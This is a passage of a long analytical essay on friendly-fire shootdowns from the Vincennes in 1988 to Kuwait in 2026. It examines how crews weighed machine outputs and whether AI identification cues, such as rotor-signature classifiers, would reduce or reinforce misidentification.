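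Scenario fulfilment fits the facts, but Crowe wrote that the inquiry had not managed to reconcile the crew's belief with the recordings. Some of the errors may have had other sources. The recorded altitude did not fall to 7,800 feet until after the missiles had struck, so some of the men may have remembered a figure they saw afterwards. Aegis also first labelled the airliner 4474, then switched to 4131, the number another US ship was using for it. Three minutes later, a British ship on the same data link used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. An operator on the Vincennes selected that number for five seconds, when that aircraft's speed was 448 knots, close to the speeds two of the men in the table remembered. The reused number could explain a wrong speed, but there is no sign that it produced the report of descent.

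The correct altitude never reached the captain directly. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, and he was concentrating on the boats. He relied on an air-defence adviser beside him. According to Crist, the adviser could have seen the rising altitude on his own console. The adviser trusted the spoken reports instead, and testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". One officer jumped up and said that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge it.

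The crew also gave too much weight to getting no answer when they broadcast warnings on a military and a civil distress frequency. The briefing for arriving ships had said that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military frequency, and Fogarty found that the standard wording did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling. An airliner's crew could easily have missed the warnings or thought they were meant for someone else.

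Crist thought the false report of descent may have been pivotal, but Crowe doubted that it had settled the matter, because an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still attack. In effect, they disagreed about a likelihood ratio. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the captain thought an attacker and an airliner equally likely, and that an attacker was ten times as likely as an airliner to be descending and a tenth as likely to be climbing. A report of descent would then raise the probability of an attacker from 50% to 91%, and a report of a climb would lower it to 9%. If attackers come in at any height, climbing or descending, either report would leave the probability near 50%.

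Crowe also thought the captain was right to have a low threshold for firing, because he had a ship and crew to protect. In Crowe's view, the captain could be justified in firing even on an unidentified aircraft if it kept approaching and might be hostile. The F-15 pilots in 1994 could not make that argument, because the helicopters did not threaten them.

### A better answer on another ship

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, was tracking the same aircraft. One of its operators read a Mode III code and concluded that the aircraft was a regular Iranian civil flight. Another sailor remembered growing excitement and yelling about a commercial aircraft. The captain judged that the aircraft was no threat, partly because of its course relative to his ship and the lack of fighter radar emissions.

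The crew of the Sides had heard the Vincennes report an F-14, so they were exposed to the same suggestion, but they still read their own equipment differently. The officer who directed their ship's weapons did not recall hearing about the civil flight, although one sailor remembered that he and a colleague had reported it to him. The captain of the Vincennes needed a second opinion, and one existed aboard the Sides, which had just come under his tactical command and shared a data link and a radio network with his ship.

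He had known about the contact for roughly four minutes, and by Crist's estimate he had less than one minute to make his final decision. Both reviewers judged the decision reasonable given what his crew had told him. Crowe wrote that Aegis had performed as designed, that identifying an aircraft's type still required human judgement, and that Iran bore the principal responsibility. He also wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Navy disciplined nobody and planned to modify the displays.

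The mistaken picture of the airliner persisted after the shootdown. In *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, the Los Angeles Times compared Crowe's first public account with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said the plane was diving, outside its normal air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles per hour.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Army battery using Patriot, a ground-based air and missile defence system, shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The pilot and navigator died. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming directly at them. They interrogated the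 contact by IFF and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

Here the mistaken belief seems to have come from the machine. Patriot's software classified missiles by flight path and other characteristics. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered many kinds from around the world, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq.

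The missing IFF reply seemed to confirm the symbol, but the software had already used that missing reply, among other evidence, to choose the symbol. If a missing reply multiplies the odds of a hostile missile by five, to take an invented figure, a crew that counts it twice multiplies them by 25. The same double counting could happen with any machine that gives a single answer without the evidence behind it.

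The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no cockpit warning. The battery could interrogate in Mode IV but had no Mode I codes. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though a transponder without power could not have replied in Mode I either. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. They lacked the wider picture of air traffic that might have shown them a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

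The inquiry thought the Patriot system would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so waiting would probably have helped. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and a crew that delayed firing at a real anti-radiation missile could have died.

A defence minister said in a written statement to the UK Parliament that no single cause was responsible for the shootdown (Hansard, 2004). *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports US Central Command's finding that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The Register (2004) quoted a description of the troops as inexperienced, whereas the Ministry of Defence summary called them fully trained. The summary did criticise the content of their training, because they had practised recognising generic threats instead of Iraqi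 weapons or false alarms.

A second Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot. Less is public about what this battery's crew saw. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, wrote that Patriot had classified one of the two friendly aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The Tornado was classified as the anti-radiation missile, so the F/A-18 must have been the one classified as a ballistic missile.

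The Board described Patriot's operation as "largely automatic". That suited heavy missile attacks, but the skies over Iraq were full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more control by the operators, better sharing of information between air-defence systems and safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also found that Mode IV had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. In a third incident, a US pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* adds that the battery had mistakenly tracked the aircraft first.

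The commander who reviewed the RAF inquiry recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controlling authority after take-off, a measure that closely resembles the Mode IV check commanders introduced over northern Iraq after the 1994 shootdown. The Tornado's ground crew had tested its Mode IV before the engines started, but there was no firm evidence that it answered any interrogation during the mission.

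### How rare an error must be

Even a machine that is seldom wrong about friendly aircraft can be wrong in a large share of the cases in which a crew fires, as the Board's figures show. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot crews wrongly shot down two aircraft, or about one per 20,500 sorties. The crews also engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, so the two errors made up 18% of 11 engagements, the same rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives.

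By that count, the odds that a target was hostile when a crew fired at it were 4.5:1. For the odds to reach the 100:1 threshold used earlier for the F-15 pilots, with the same nine real missiles, wrongful shootdowns would have had to be about 22 times rarer, or roughly one in 450,000 sorties.

A threshold of 100:1 is too strict for a battery under missile attack, because missing a real missile could kill many people. If missing one were as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, odds of 4.5:1 would be more than enough. But the overall figure overstates the reliability of the symbol that misled the crew who shot down the Tornado. All nine real targets were ballistic missiles, and the Board's summary mentions no engagement of a genuine anti-radiation missile. Crews needed to know how often each symbol was right in that war, and they could not learn this from a general instruction to trust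 the system.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. The two aviators in the destroyed jet ejected and survived. Ships in the area were defending themselves against missiles and drones from the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. A Business Insider article reposted by Ubiratã Online says the ship also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

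The Navy released its findings on 4 December 2025, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a 152-page report that attributes the shootdown to a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Seawaves' summary of the findings also cites a lack of integrated training opportunities.

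A broken system may show nothing, show a friend as unknown or show a false threat. A crew that knows its equipment is unreliable may also disregard a correct reading. The list of causes alone therefore does not establish whether this crew followed a machine's error or overlooked a correct reading.

The Navy judged the Gettysburg's captain more harshly than it had the captain of the Vincennes. It called his decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. A senior Navy official told reporters that the service had taken action against all the operators involved, but he would not publish the details.

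Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) reports that the pilot of the jet the Gettysburg hit was descending towards his carrier, the USS Harry S. Truman, when he saw the missile rise. The Tornado was also descending to its base, and the F/A-18 of 2003 was returning to its carrier. A returning aircraft flies towards the people defending its base or carrier and loses height, much as an attacking missile may do. In such cases, flight path is poor evidence of hostility, whether a person or a computer judges it.

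### Kuwait, March 2026

The most recent and least certain case is the loss of three US Air Force F-15E fighters over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026 (late on 1 March in Washington), during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) quotes US Central Command, which called the loss an apparent friendly-fire incident and said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake. Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking at the time.

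A more detailed account comes from unnamed people who spoke to the press. According to Zougla's Greek summary of the *Wall Street Journal* report, the newspaper relied on three sources who knew the investigation's first findings, and Reuters could not verify what they said.

| Claim | Who made it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwaiti air defences shot down the three jets by mistake | US Central Command | On the record, as an "apparent" friendly-fire incident |
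| Hostile fire did not cause the loss | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | On the record |
| One Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles at the jets | Unnamed sources of the Wall Street Journal | Preliminary and unconfirmed |
| Kuwaiti forces declared the jets hostile when they appeared on radar | The same sources, as other outlets retold them | Third-hand |
| Iran shot down the jets | Iran | Contradicts the US statements |

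In *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, Ryan writes that early official statements did not specify whether the weapons came from the ground or from another aircraft, and that Central Command declined to comment further. Those statements are compatible with a shootdown by an F/A-18 on an air-defence mission, but do not confirm it.

The official statements also leave open what a radar or IFF display showed, how long anyone had to decide, and whether anyone saw the F-15Es by eye. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* reports that it was unclear whether the American jets had their IFF switched on. A former US fighter pilot quoted there, who was not part of the investigation, found the incident "perplexing" because an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft and a silent transponder is no reason to fire. If the account that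 a single pilot shot down all three jets is right, one mistaken belief may have caused all three losses, just as a single misidentification led to the loss of both Black Hawks in 1994.

No final report had come to light by early October 2026, which is not unusual, since the Navy took almost a year to publish its findings on the Gettysburg. The official classification seems stable so far. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reported in September that US Congressional Research Service data listed all three jets as losses to friendly fire.

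### What the crews followed and what they ignored

The Vincennes crew ignored a correct altitude reading and accepted a stray IFF reply within about four minutes of each other. Because a crew can wrongly reject one machine output and wrongly accept another in the same accident, comparing individual outputs is more useful than comparing whole accidents.

| Machine output | Was it right about the aircraft? | What people did |
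|---|---|---|
| Vincennes: rising altitude | Yes | Reported a descent |
| Vincennes: one Mode II reply | No, it probably came from another aircraft | Identified an F-14 |
| Tornado: symbol for an anti-radiation missile | No | Fired |
| F/A-18 in 2003: classification as a ballistic missile | No | Fired |
| Black Hawks: Mode IV reply of about a second | Probably | Discounted it |
| Black Hawks: IFF replies on AWACS screens | Yes | Did not tell the pilots |

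In each row, people either acted on output that pointed to an enemy or failed to act on output that pointed away from one. The Patriot cases look like automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output, or lack of output, instead of checking the evidence oneself. The Vincennes altitude case looks like the reverse, a failure to follow the machine's output. An existing belief that the aircraft was attacking could explain both Vincennes rows, because the Mode II reply supported that belief and the altitude contradicted it. Existing belief explains the Tornado case less well, since there is no evidence that the battery's crew suspected an anti-radiation missile before the symbol appeared.

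The pattern in the table is weaker evidence than it seems, because every row comes from an accident in which someone fired on friends or civilians. In each case, those who fired must have given more weight to the evidence for an enemy than to the evidence against. The same pattern would appear if crews nearly always weighed machine outputs correctly and only their rare failures led to an inquiry. Cases in which crews noticed a friendly reply and held fire are missing from the table because there was no accident to investigate. In the month before the Vincennes shot down the airliner, US ships in the region challenged 150 aircraft, two of them commercial.

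These accidents show that a crew can keep a false belief despite correct data from a machine, or form one because the machine misidentified an aircraft. They cannot show which failure is more common, or whether crews with such machines make fewer mistakes than crews without them. That would require counting every encounter and recording whether the machine was right and whether the crew followed it. Even the Patriot figures, the only ones here with a total number of flights, leave out the times the system labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile and the crew held their fire.

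## What an AI identification cue measures and where it errs

Engineers wrote the rules for Aegis and Patriot, but a learned model derives its rules from labelled examples, such as thousands of radar returns that people have marked "Black Hawk" or "Hind". Whether such a model would have helped the F-15 pilots in 1994 depends mainly on its inputs. A model that measured the helicopters' rotors would have used evidence the pilots lacked, while one that relied on the tasking order would have repeated their mistake about who was flying.

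### Signals that need no reply

IFF depends on an answer from the other aircraft. Noncooperative identification uses signals that an aircraft emits or reflects whether or not its crew helps. The Office of Technology Assessment described the main methods in 1993, ten months before the shootdown.

The simplest method is to listen for the other aircraft's radio and radar signals. Every radio and radar transmits at characteristic frequencies, and radar pulses also have a distinctive shape and repetition rate, so a receiver can compare the signals with a library of known transmitters. The captain of USS Sides used a crude version in 1988 when he took the lack of fighter radar emissions as a sign that Flight 655 was harmless. The method fails if the other crew transmits nothing. The office suggested that a pilot might provoke a transmission, for example by seeming to threaten the other aircraft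 so that its crew turned on a defensive radar.

Another method uses radar waves that enter a jet engine's air intake and bounce off the spinning blades inside, which changes their frequency in a pattern that depends on the engine. The pattern identifies the engine, not the aircraft. The civilian Boeing 757 and the military C-17 transport have the same engine, while the engine varies among F-16s. The radar also needs a suitable angle to the target.

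High-resolution radar measures an aircraft's structure. An ordinary radar pulse lasts about a microsecond and is about 300 metres long, so an aircraft appears as a blob. A pulse of a few nanoseconds is a metre or so long and can separate the reflections from different parts of the aircraft. Because those reflections change with the viewing angle, the system needs a catalogue of each aircraft's reflections from every side. The office wrote of cataloguing "all potentially hostile aircraft". A catalogue of only those aircraft would omit the Black Hawk, and a system that always chose the closest match would then identify a Black Hawk as hostile.

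A visible-light camera can show paint and flags. An infrared camera shows differences in heat and works at night, but it would probably not distinguish the desert tan of the Iraqi Hinds from the dark green of the Black Hawks. Both show less detail as distance increases. If each pixel covers 50 microradians, a 15-metre fuselage seen from the side would be about 27 pixels long at seven miles, where the lead pilot reportedly first saw a helicopter, and a one-metre flag would span fewer than two. At 20 miles the fuselage would be about nine pixels long.

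When both sides fly the same type of aircraft, knowing the type isn't enough to determine nationality without other evidence, such as visible markings. The office reported that the US military services agreed no single measurement would be enough to identify an enemy.

### Telling a Black Hawk from a Hind by its rotor

A helicopter's rotor is a good target for radar because the blades move much faster than the helicopter's body. The Doppler effect changes the frequency of a reflected wave by 2v/λ, where v is the speed of the reflecting surface towards the radar and λ is the wavelength. For a 10-gigahertz radar, a blade tip approaching at 225 metres per second produces a shift of about 15 kilohertz. *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats* (2022) illustrates this with a four-bladed helicopter, whose body produces a constant shift while its blades produce a changing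 pattern.

A blade also produces a strong, brief reflection, called a blade flash, when it is at right angles to the radar's line of sight. Berndt, Nel and colleagues (2021), in *Probability of Helicopter Blade Flash Interception in Search Radar*, give the rate for a rotor with N blades that turns f times per second:

flashes per second = N × f if N is even, or 2N × f if N is odd.

With an even number of blades, opposite blades flash together. With an odd number, each blade flashes alone, twice per turn.

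This difference would help distinguish the Black Hawk from the Hind, the helicopter it was mistaken for in 1994. The Black Hawk's main rotor has four blades, as AirVectors notes, and the Hind's has five. If both turned at 250 revolutions per minute, the Black Hawk would produce about 17 flashes per second and the Hind about 42. External fuel tanks would not change those rates.

The radar can miss these flashes, however. By the formulas of Berndt and colleagues, a flash from a four-bladed helicopter lasts about 33 microseconds at 10 gigahertz, so the radar must send about 30,000 pulses per second to be sure that one arrives during the flash. It must also stay on the target for 60 milliseconds to be sure of one flash from this Black Hawk, and for twice as long to be sure of two, which it needs to measure the interval between flashes. A search radar with a rotating antenna rarely catches a flash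 in a single sweep. A radar that tracks one target illuminates it continuously, and the lead pilot had locked his radar onto the contact about eight minutes before he fired.

Time would therefore not have been the main difficulty in 1994. Mountains could have blocked the signal, reflections from the ground could have hidden it, and two helicopters flying close together could have produced overlapping flashes. Berndt and colleagues calculated only the chance of catching a flash, not the chance of identifying a helicopter correctly. They also warn that blades bend in flight, so opposite blades may not flash at exactly the same moment.

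Recent measurements confirm that rotors leave distinct patterns in radio signals. In *Characterization of Helicopter Rotor Blade Modulation in UHF and Microwave Bands*, Keusgen, Schultze and colleagues (2026) sent signals through the turning rotors of three military helicopters to a receiver on a 40-metre tower. The patterns were clear at 4.9 and 27.1 gigahertz but almost absent at 302 megahertz. Blades crossed the signal 42.5 times per second on a three-bladed drone, 21.8 times on the four-bladed Tiger and 18.5 times on the six-bladed CH-53. The CH-53 had the lowest rate despite having the most blades because its rotor turns slowly, so the rate alone does not show how many blades a helicopter has. The study was about communications, and its measurements were made on the ground at distances under 100 metres. Keusgen and colleagues suggest that the patterns could help to classify helicopters,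 but they did not test a classifier.

Engineers already understood this principle in 1994. *Apparatus for the observation and indentification of helicopters*, a US patent granted five months after the shootdown, combines the flash rate with the symmetry of the rotor. La Grange and Hol write that this gives a "substantially unambiguous indication of the helicopter type", but that is an inventors' claim and not a test result. The F-15 pilots' checks on the day of the shootdown (IFF, the AWACS and their own eyes) did not include this method.

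### From a signal to a class score

A classifier takes in a signal, such as an image or a radar spectrum, and computes a number for each class it has learned. During training, a program adjusts the classifier until the highest number usually belongs to the correct class. Many classifiers then convert the raw numbers z into scores with a formula called softmax:

score for class i = exp(zᵢ) ÷ the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all classes j.

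Suppose the raw numbers are 3 for a Hind, 1 for a Black Hawk and 0 for a third type of helicopter. The scores are then 84%, 11% and 4%. A pilot should treat these scores as probabilities only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that answers it scores at 84% are correct about 84% of the time.

The scores also depend on how common each class was in training. If the examples included nine Hinds for every Black Hawk, a classifier that had learned nothing about the signal could still give "Hind" a score of 90%. An engineer can measure how much the signal adds by dividing the odds from the score by the odds in the training examples. Here, 9:1 divided by 9:1 gives a likelihood ratio of 1, so the signal has added nothing. A classifier trained mostly on enemy aircraft can therefore be biased toward identifying aircraft as enemies, even without access to the day's flight schedule.

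### Combining the score with other evidence

Sensor fusion is the process of combining measurements from several sources into one picture. The software first has to decide which measurements belong to the same aircraft. The Vincennes crew got this step wrong when they attributed a stray Mode II reply to the airliner. The software can then combine the evidence about identity. In the simplest method, it multiplies the starting odds by a likelihood ratio for each item:

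final odds = starting odds × IFF × flight plan × rotor signature × image.

This works only if each item adds information the others don't. If the starting odds come from the tasking order and the software then treats the flow sheet as a separate flight plan, it counts the same information twice. Patriot's symbol created the same risk in 2003.

Datalinks, which let aircraft and ground stations exchange tracks automatically, can make one identification look like several. Suppose a lead pilot labels a contact "hostile" and his aircraft shares the label. If a second aircraft's computer treats the label as a new measurement and sends back its own "hostile" track, the lead pilot seems to have confirmation. Engineers call this data incest. They can prevent it by recording the source of each piece of evidence, so that the software does not count the same evidence twice.

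A network can also give pilots evidence they would otherwise lack. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that a radar aircraft can sometimes follow an enemy aircraft from take-off, and that few people would dispute an identification based on its airfield. The same reasoning could identify a friendly helicopter followed from Zakhu. But the office warned that a radar may lose an aircraft behind mountains, leaving its origin unknown when it reappears, as happened with the Black Hawks on 14 April.

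### What companies and the military have tested

The closest public example of an AI identification cue in a fighter is Project Overwatch, a trial on an F-35 at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Lockheed Martin (2026), which makes the F-35, announced the trial on 23 February and said that a learned model had for the first time generated "an independent Combat ID on the pilot's display" in flight. According to Breaking Defense's *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts* (2026), the company paid for the work itself and released few details.

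Overwatch identifies the sources of radio and radar transmissions and does not recognise an aircraft's shape or rotor. The best description of what the pilot saw is in *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses* (Trevithick, 2026), in which a company spokesperson says that the display showed information from both the existing identification system and the new one in the same format. The pilot could therefore compare the two identifications, at least during the test. The Jerusalem Post reports that the pilot remains fully responsible for the final decision and that its sources did not know how long equipping the F-35 fleet would take.

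Lockheed Martin may have used "independent" to mean only that the model reached its own answer. The company has not said that the model used different sensors from the existing system. If both analyse the same received signal, a distorted or deceptive signal could mislead both, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

Lockheed Martin claims that the model resolved ambiguities and sped up the pilot's decisions, but neither its release nor the press reports state how many transmitters the model identified, how often it was wrong, or whether any of the transmitters belonged to friendly forces. The company also chose the test, which Trimble's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI-Trained Fix For F-35 Combat ID* describes as a company-led event that gave the F-35's fusion system a confusing set of inputs.

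One demonstration could not establish a low error rate. To be 95% confident that a model wrongly labels fewer than 1% of friendly aircraft as hostile, testers would need about 300 independent encounters with friendly aircraft without an error. A model with a 1% error rate would still have about a 5% chance of passing that test. The encounters would also have to include the conditions that pilots meet in combat.

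Other recent tests address related problems. FlightGlobal reports that Raytheon flew an AI-assisted radar warning receiver, which alerts pilots to radars that may threaten them, on an F-16 in December 2024. According to TWZ's *AI-Enabled Cognitive Electronic Warfare Capability Plugs Into F-16's Existing Radar Warning Receiver*, the software works with a receiver that tanker and cargo aircraft also carry.

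In a test announced in August 2026, an AI agent flew the X-62A, an experimental fighter, through 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* adds that the agent used an infrared sensor to follow the heat of a T-38 jet. The test covered finding and approaching a target that the testers had already chosen. The F-15 pilots had also managed to find and approach the helicopters in 1994.

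The US Army is developing image recognition for drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*, the Army trains its models to find hidden or camouflaged targets using pictures of targets from various environments. It has tried the technology with an operational unit and plans a live flight test in Arizona. The announcement gives no error rates.

### How a classifier goes wrong

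A classifier can fail on a familiar aircraft in an unfamiliar configuration. The helicopter photographs the F-15 pilots studied did not show a Black Hawk with external fuel tanks. A classifier trained on the same photographs could have learned to associate projections at the sides with Hinds.

An overall accuracy figure can hide this weakness. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of Hinds and 90% of ordinary Black Hawks, but labels 60% of Black Hawks with tanks as Hinds. A pilot who knows only the overall figure will give the answer "Hind" a likelihood ratio of 9 (90% divided by 10%). If the choice is between a Hind and a Black Hawk with tanks, the correct ratio is only 1.5 (90% divided by 60%). If his odds were 38:1 in favour of an enemy before the cue, he would raise them to 342:1 instead of 57:1.

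A poor viewing angle can cause the same confusion, and more images from that angle do not fix it. Suppose a Hind is twice as likely as a Black Hawk to produce a particular image from above. Software that treated ten nearly identical images as independent would multiply the odds of a Hind by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, when it should multiply them by only 2 if the later images added nothing new. A camera could still improve on the pilots' brief looks by recording the helicopters for longer or from several directions.

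A classifier also has difficulty with aircraft types that were not in its training data. Softmax always divides 100% among the trained classes, so an unknown type can receive a high score for the wrong class. *Near out-of-distribution detection for low-resolution radar micro-Doppler signatures* (2022) studies methods for detecting such targets, using simulated radar returns from helicopter-like targets with one, two, four or six blades. A five-bladed Hind would fit none of those classes, so the safe output would be "unknown".

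Identification software can fail to recognise even a known object. Trevithick describes a case from F-35 patrols near Ukraine in which pilots knew from intelligence that they were looking at an SA-20, a Russian-made air-defence system, but the aircraft did not identify it. The wing's commander thought the system might have been operating in a mode that the aircraft had not encountered before. The F-35 flagged the signal for analysis, and specialists then updated its library. This failure was much safer than a confident misidentification because the pilots knew that the aircraft had not identified the system.

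Overconfident scores are dangerous even when the classifier usually chooses the right class. If it gives its answers a score of 99% but is right only 90% of the time, a pilot who trusts the score will use a likelihood ratio of 99 when he should use 9. This can make him too sure that an aircraft is friendly or that it is hostile.

Errors can also spread between aircraft. After the Overwatch flight, engineers labelled new transmitters, retrained the model within minutes and reloaded it for the next flight. Fast updates could have helped with the unrecognised SA-20. But if someone mislabelled a friendly transmitter, every aircraft with the update could make the same mistake. A second F-35 with the same model would then be a poor check on the first, much as the 1994 wingman was a poor check on the lead pilot because both had studied the same photographs.

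### What each input would have added in 1994

The value of a cue on 14 April would have depended on which of the operation's existing errors entered it.

| Input to the cue | Error it would have shared with the pilots | How it could still have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Air Tasking Order or flow sheet | The belief that no friendly helicopters were in the zone | Late changes to flights |
| Missing IFF replies on the F-15s | The treatment of silence as a sign of an enemy | The unexplained fault or obstruction behind the silence |
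| Symbols on the AWACS screens | The absence of the helicopters, whose symbols the crew had removed | Lost or misplaced tracks |
| The lead pilot's report of Hinds | His misidentification | Repetition over a datalink |
| Image from above | None about who was flying, but possibly the confusion of fuel tanks with weapons | Distance, haze or an unfamiliar view |
| Radio emissions | None about who was flying | Few transmissions to detect |
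| Rotor signature | None of these | Mountains, ground reflections or overlapping signals |

The AWACS row applies only to a cue that relied on the crew's symbols. A cue that used the IFF replies reaching the AWACS would have had strong evidence that the aircraft were friendly.

The earlier example shows how much the choice of input matters. The uninformed pilot began with odds of 19:1 in favour of an enemy, and his brief look raised them to 38:1. Suppose he now receives a cue from a classifier that uses only the rotor signature and is right 90% of the time for both types of helicopter.

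| What the pilot receives | Likelihood ratio he applies | His odds for "hostile" |
|---|---|---|
| "Black Hawk" from the rotor classifier | 1:9 | 4.2:1 (81%) |
| The same answer, and he also counts the Mode IV reply | 1:9, then 1:20 | 0.21:1 (17%) |
| "Hind" from the rotor classifier | 9:1 | 342:1 (99.7%) |
| "Hostile" from a cue that only restates the 19:1 expectation | 19:1, though it deserves 1:1 | 722:1 (99.9%) |

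The correct answer, "Black Hawk", would not by itself convince the pilot that the helicopter was friendly, but it could change whether he fired. With a threshold of 100:1, he should already have held fire at 38:1. A pilot eager for a kill, with a threshold of 10:1, would have fired at 38:1 but held fire once the answer lowered the odds to 4.2:1. If a pilot had given his look too much weight and reached 380:1, the answer would have lowered his odds to about 42:1, also below the 100:1 threshold.

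The third row shows the harm an imperfect classifier can do. The classifier would label one Black Hawk in ten a "Hind", and the pilot would then have more reason to fire than before.

In the last row, the cue only repeats the expectation the pilot started with, so he has learned nothing, yet his odds now exceed 100:1. A cue that counted the missing IFF replies as new evidence would mislead him in the same way, because his starting odds already took them into account.

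A fused cue can even hide evidence that the target is friendly. Suppose the software starts with the tasking order's odds of 19:1 that the target is an enemy, and the rotor classifier then returns "Black Hawk". The odds fall to 2.1:1 but still favour an enemy, so a machine verdict (a single answer without the evidence behind it) would be "hostile". If the pilot treated the 2.1:1 as new evidence, he would raise his own odds from 38:1 to 80:1. If he saw only the rotor result, he would lower them to 4.2:1.

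## When a machine verdict strengthens a mistaken belief

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that a pilot gives a cue the weight it deserves. If he gives a machine verdict more weight when it fits what he already thinks, even a fairly accurate cue might strengthen his mistakes more often than it corrects them. The argument for expecting this has four steps:

1. The pilot already expects an enemy.
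2. If the verdict is "hostile", he accepts it without checking the evidence behind it.
3. If the verdict is "friendly", he discounts it.
4. A verdict will therefore make mistaken pilots surer more often than it corrects them.

The lead pilot's conduct in 1994 resembles the first three steps. He thought the contact was probably hostile, took the wingman's "Tally two" as confirmation, and put the brief Mode IV reply down to an equipment anomaly. But he was one man responding to a colleague and a transponder, so only experiments can show whether people generally treat a machine's advice this way. The conclusion also depends on how often the machine makes the same mistake as the pilot, which the first three steps leave out.

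### Following the machine, or following it when it agrees

A pilot could rely too much on a machine through either of two habits: automation bias, which is following it whatever he thought before, or selective adherence, which is following it mainly when it confirms what he thought. Health Education England, a training body for the British health service, names the two halves of selective adherence separately, calling uncritical acceptance of agreeable AI advice "confirmation bias" and hasty dismissal of contrary advice "rejection bias". A third habit, algorithm aversion, is preferring one's own judgement even when there is good reason to think the machine is more reliable.

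These habits have different consequences for a pilot who wrongly believes that a helicopter is hostile.

| Habit | If the verdict is "hostile" | If the verdict is "friendly" |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | He follows it | He follows it and holds fire |
| Selective adherence | He becomes surer | He discounts it and may fire |
| Algorithm aversion | He keeps his own view | He keeps his own view and may fire |

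If automation bias had led the pilots to defer to a machine, a correct identification would have saved the Black Hawks. The argument that a machine verdict strengthens a mistaken belief depends on selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it matches what one already believes. Evidence that people follow wrong advice from machines therefore supports this argument only if they also resist correct advice that contradicts their beliefs.

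### Aids that answer "friend" or "unknown"

Some combat identification aids for soldiers work like IFF. The soldier queries a target, and the aid shows "friend" if a transponder replies and "unknown" if none does. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, gave such an aid to 24 people in a simulated shooting task. They varied the aid's reliability and told only half the participants how reliable it was. The participants who were told matched their readiness to shoot to the aid's reliability better than those who were not.

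In the field, it would be harder to tell people how reliable "unknown" is because, as with a missing IFF reply, its reliability depends on the mix of friends and enemies present. A soldier who had trained among equal numbers of both could badly misjudge an "unknown" in an area full of friends.

People often neglect base rates, which means they give too little weight to how common each possibility is. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) treats this as a particular problem for people who use AI tools. Base rate neglect complicates the reinforcement argument, because a pilot who neglected base rates would rely too little on his expectation and too much on the cue. A correct "friendly" would then affect him more than it should.

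How an aid is presented also matters. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) gave 41 people advice from an imperfect aid during a target detection task. They presented the aid as an expert or a novice and varied its stated confidence between 25% and 75%. Participants were more willing to comply with the highly confident expert. This is a reason to worry about a bare, confident verdict, especially since a classifier's confidence score can be much higher than its accuracy.

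Both experiments are from 2009, long before current learned models. Later work supports them on one point, that people respond to what they hear about an adviser's quality.

### Identifying aircraft with advice

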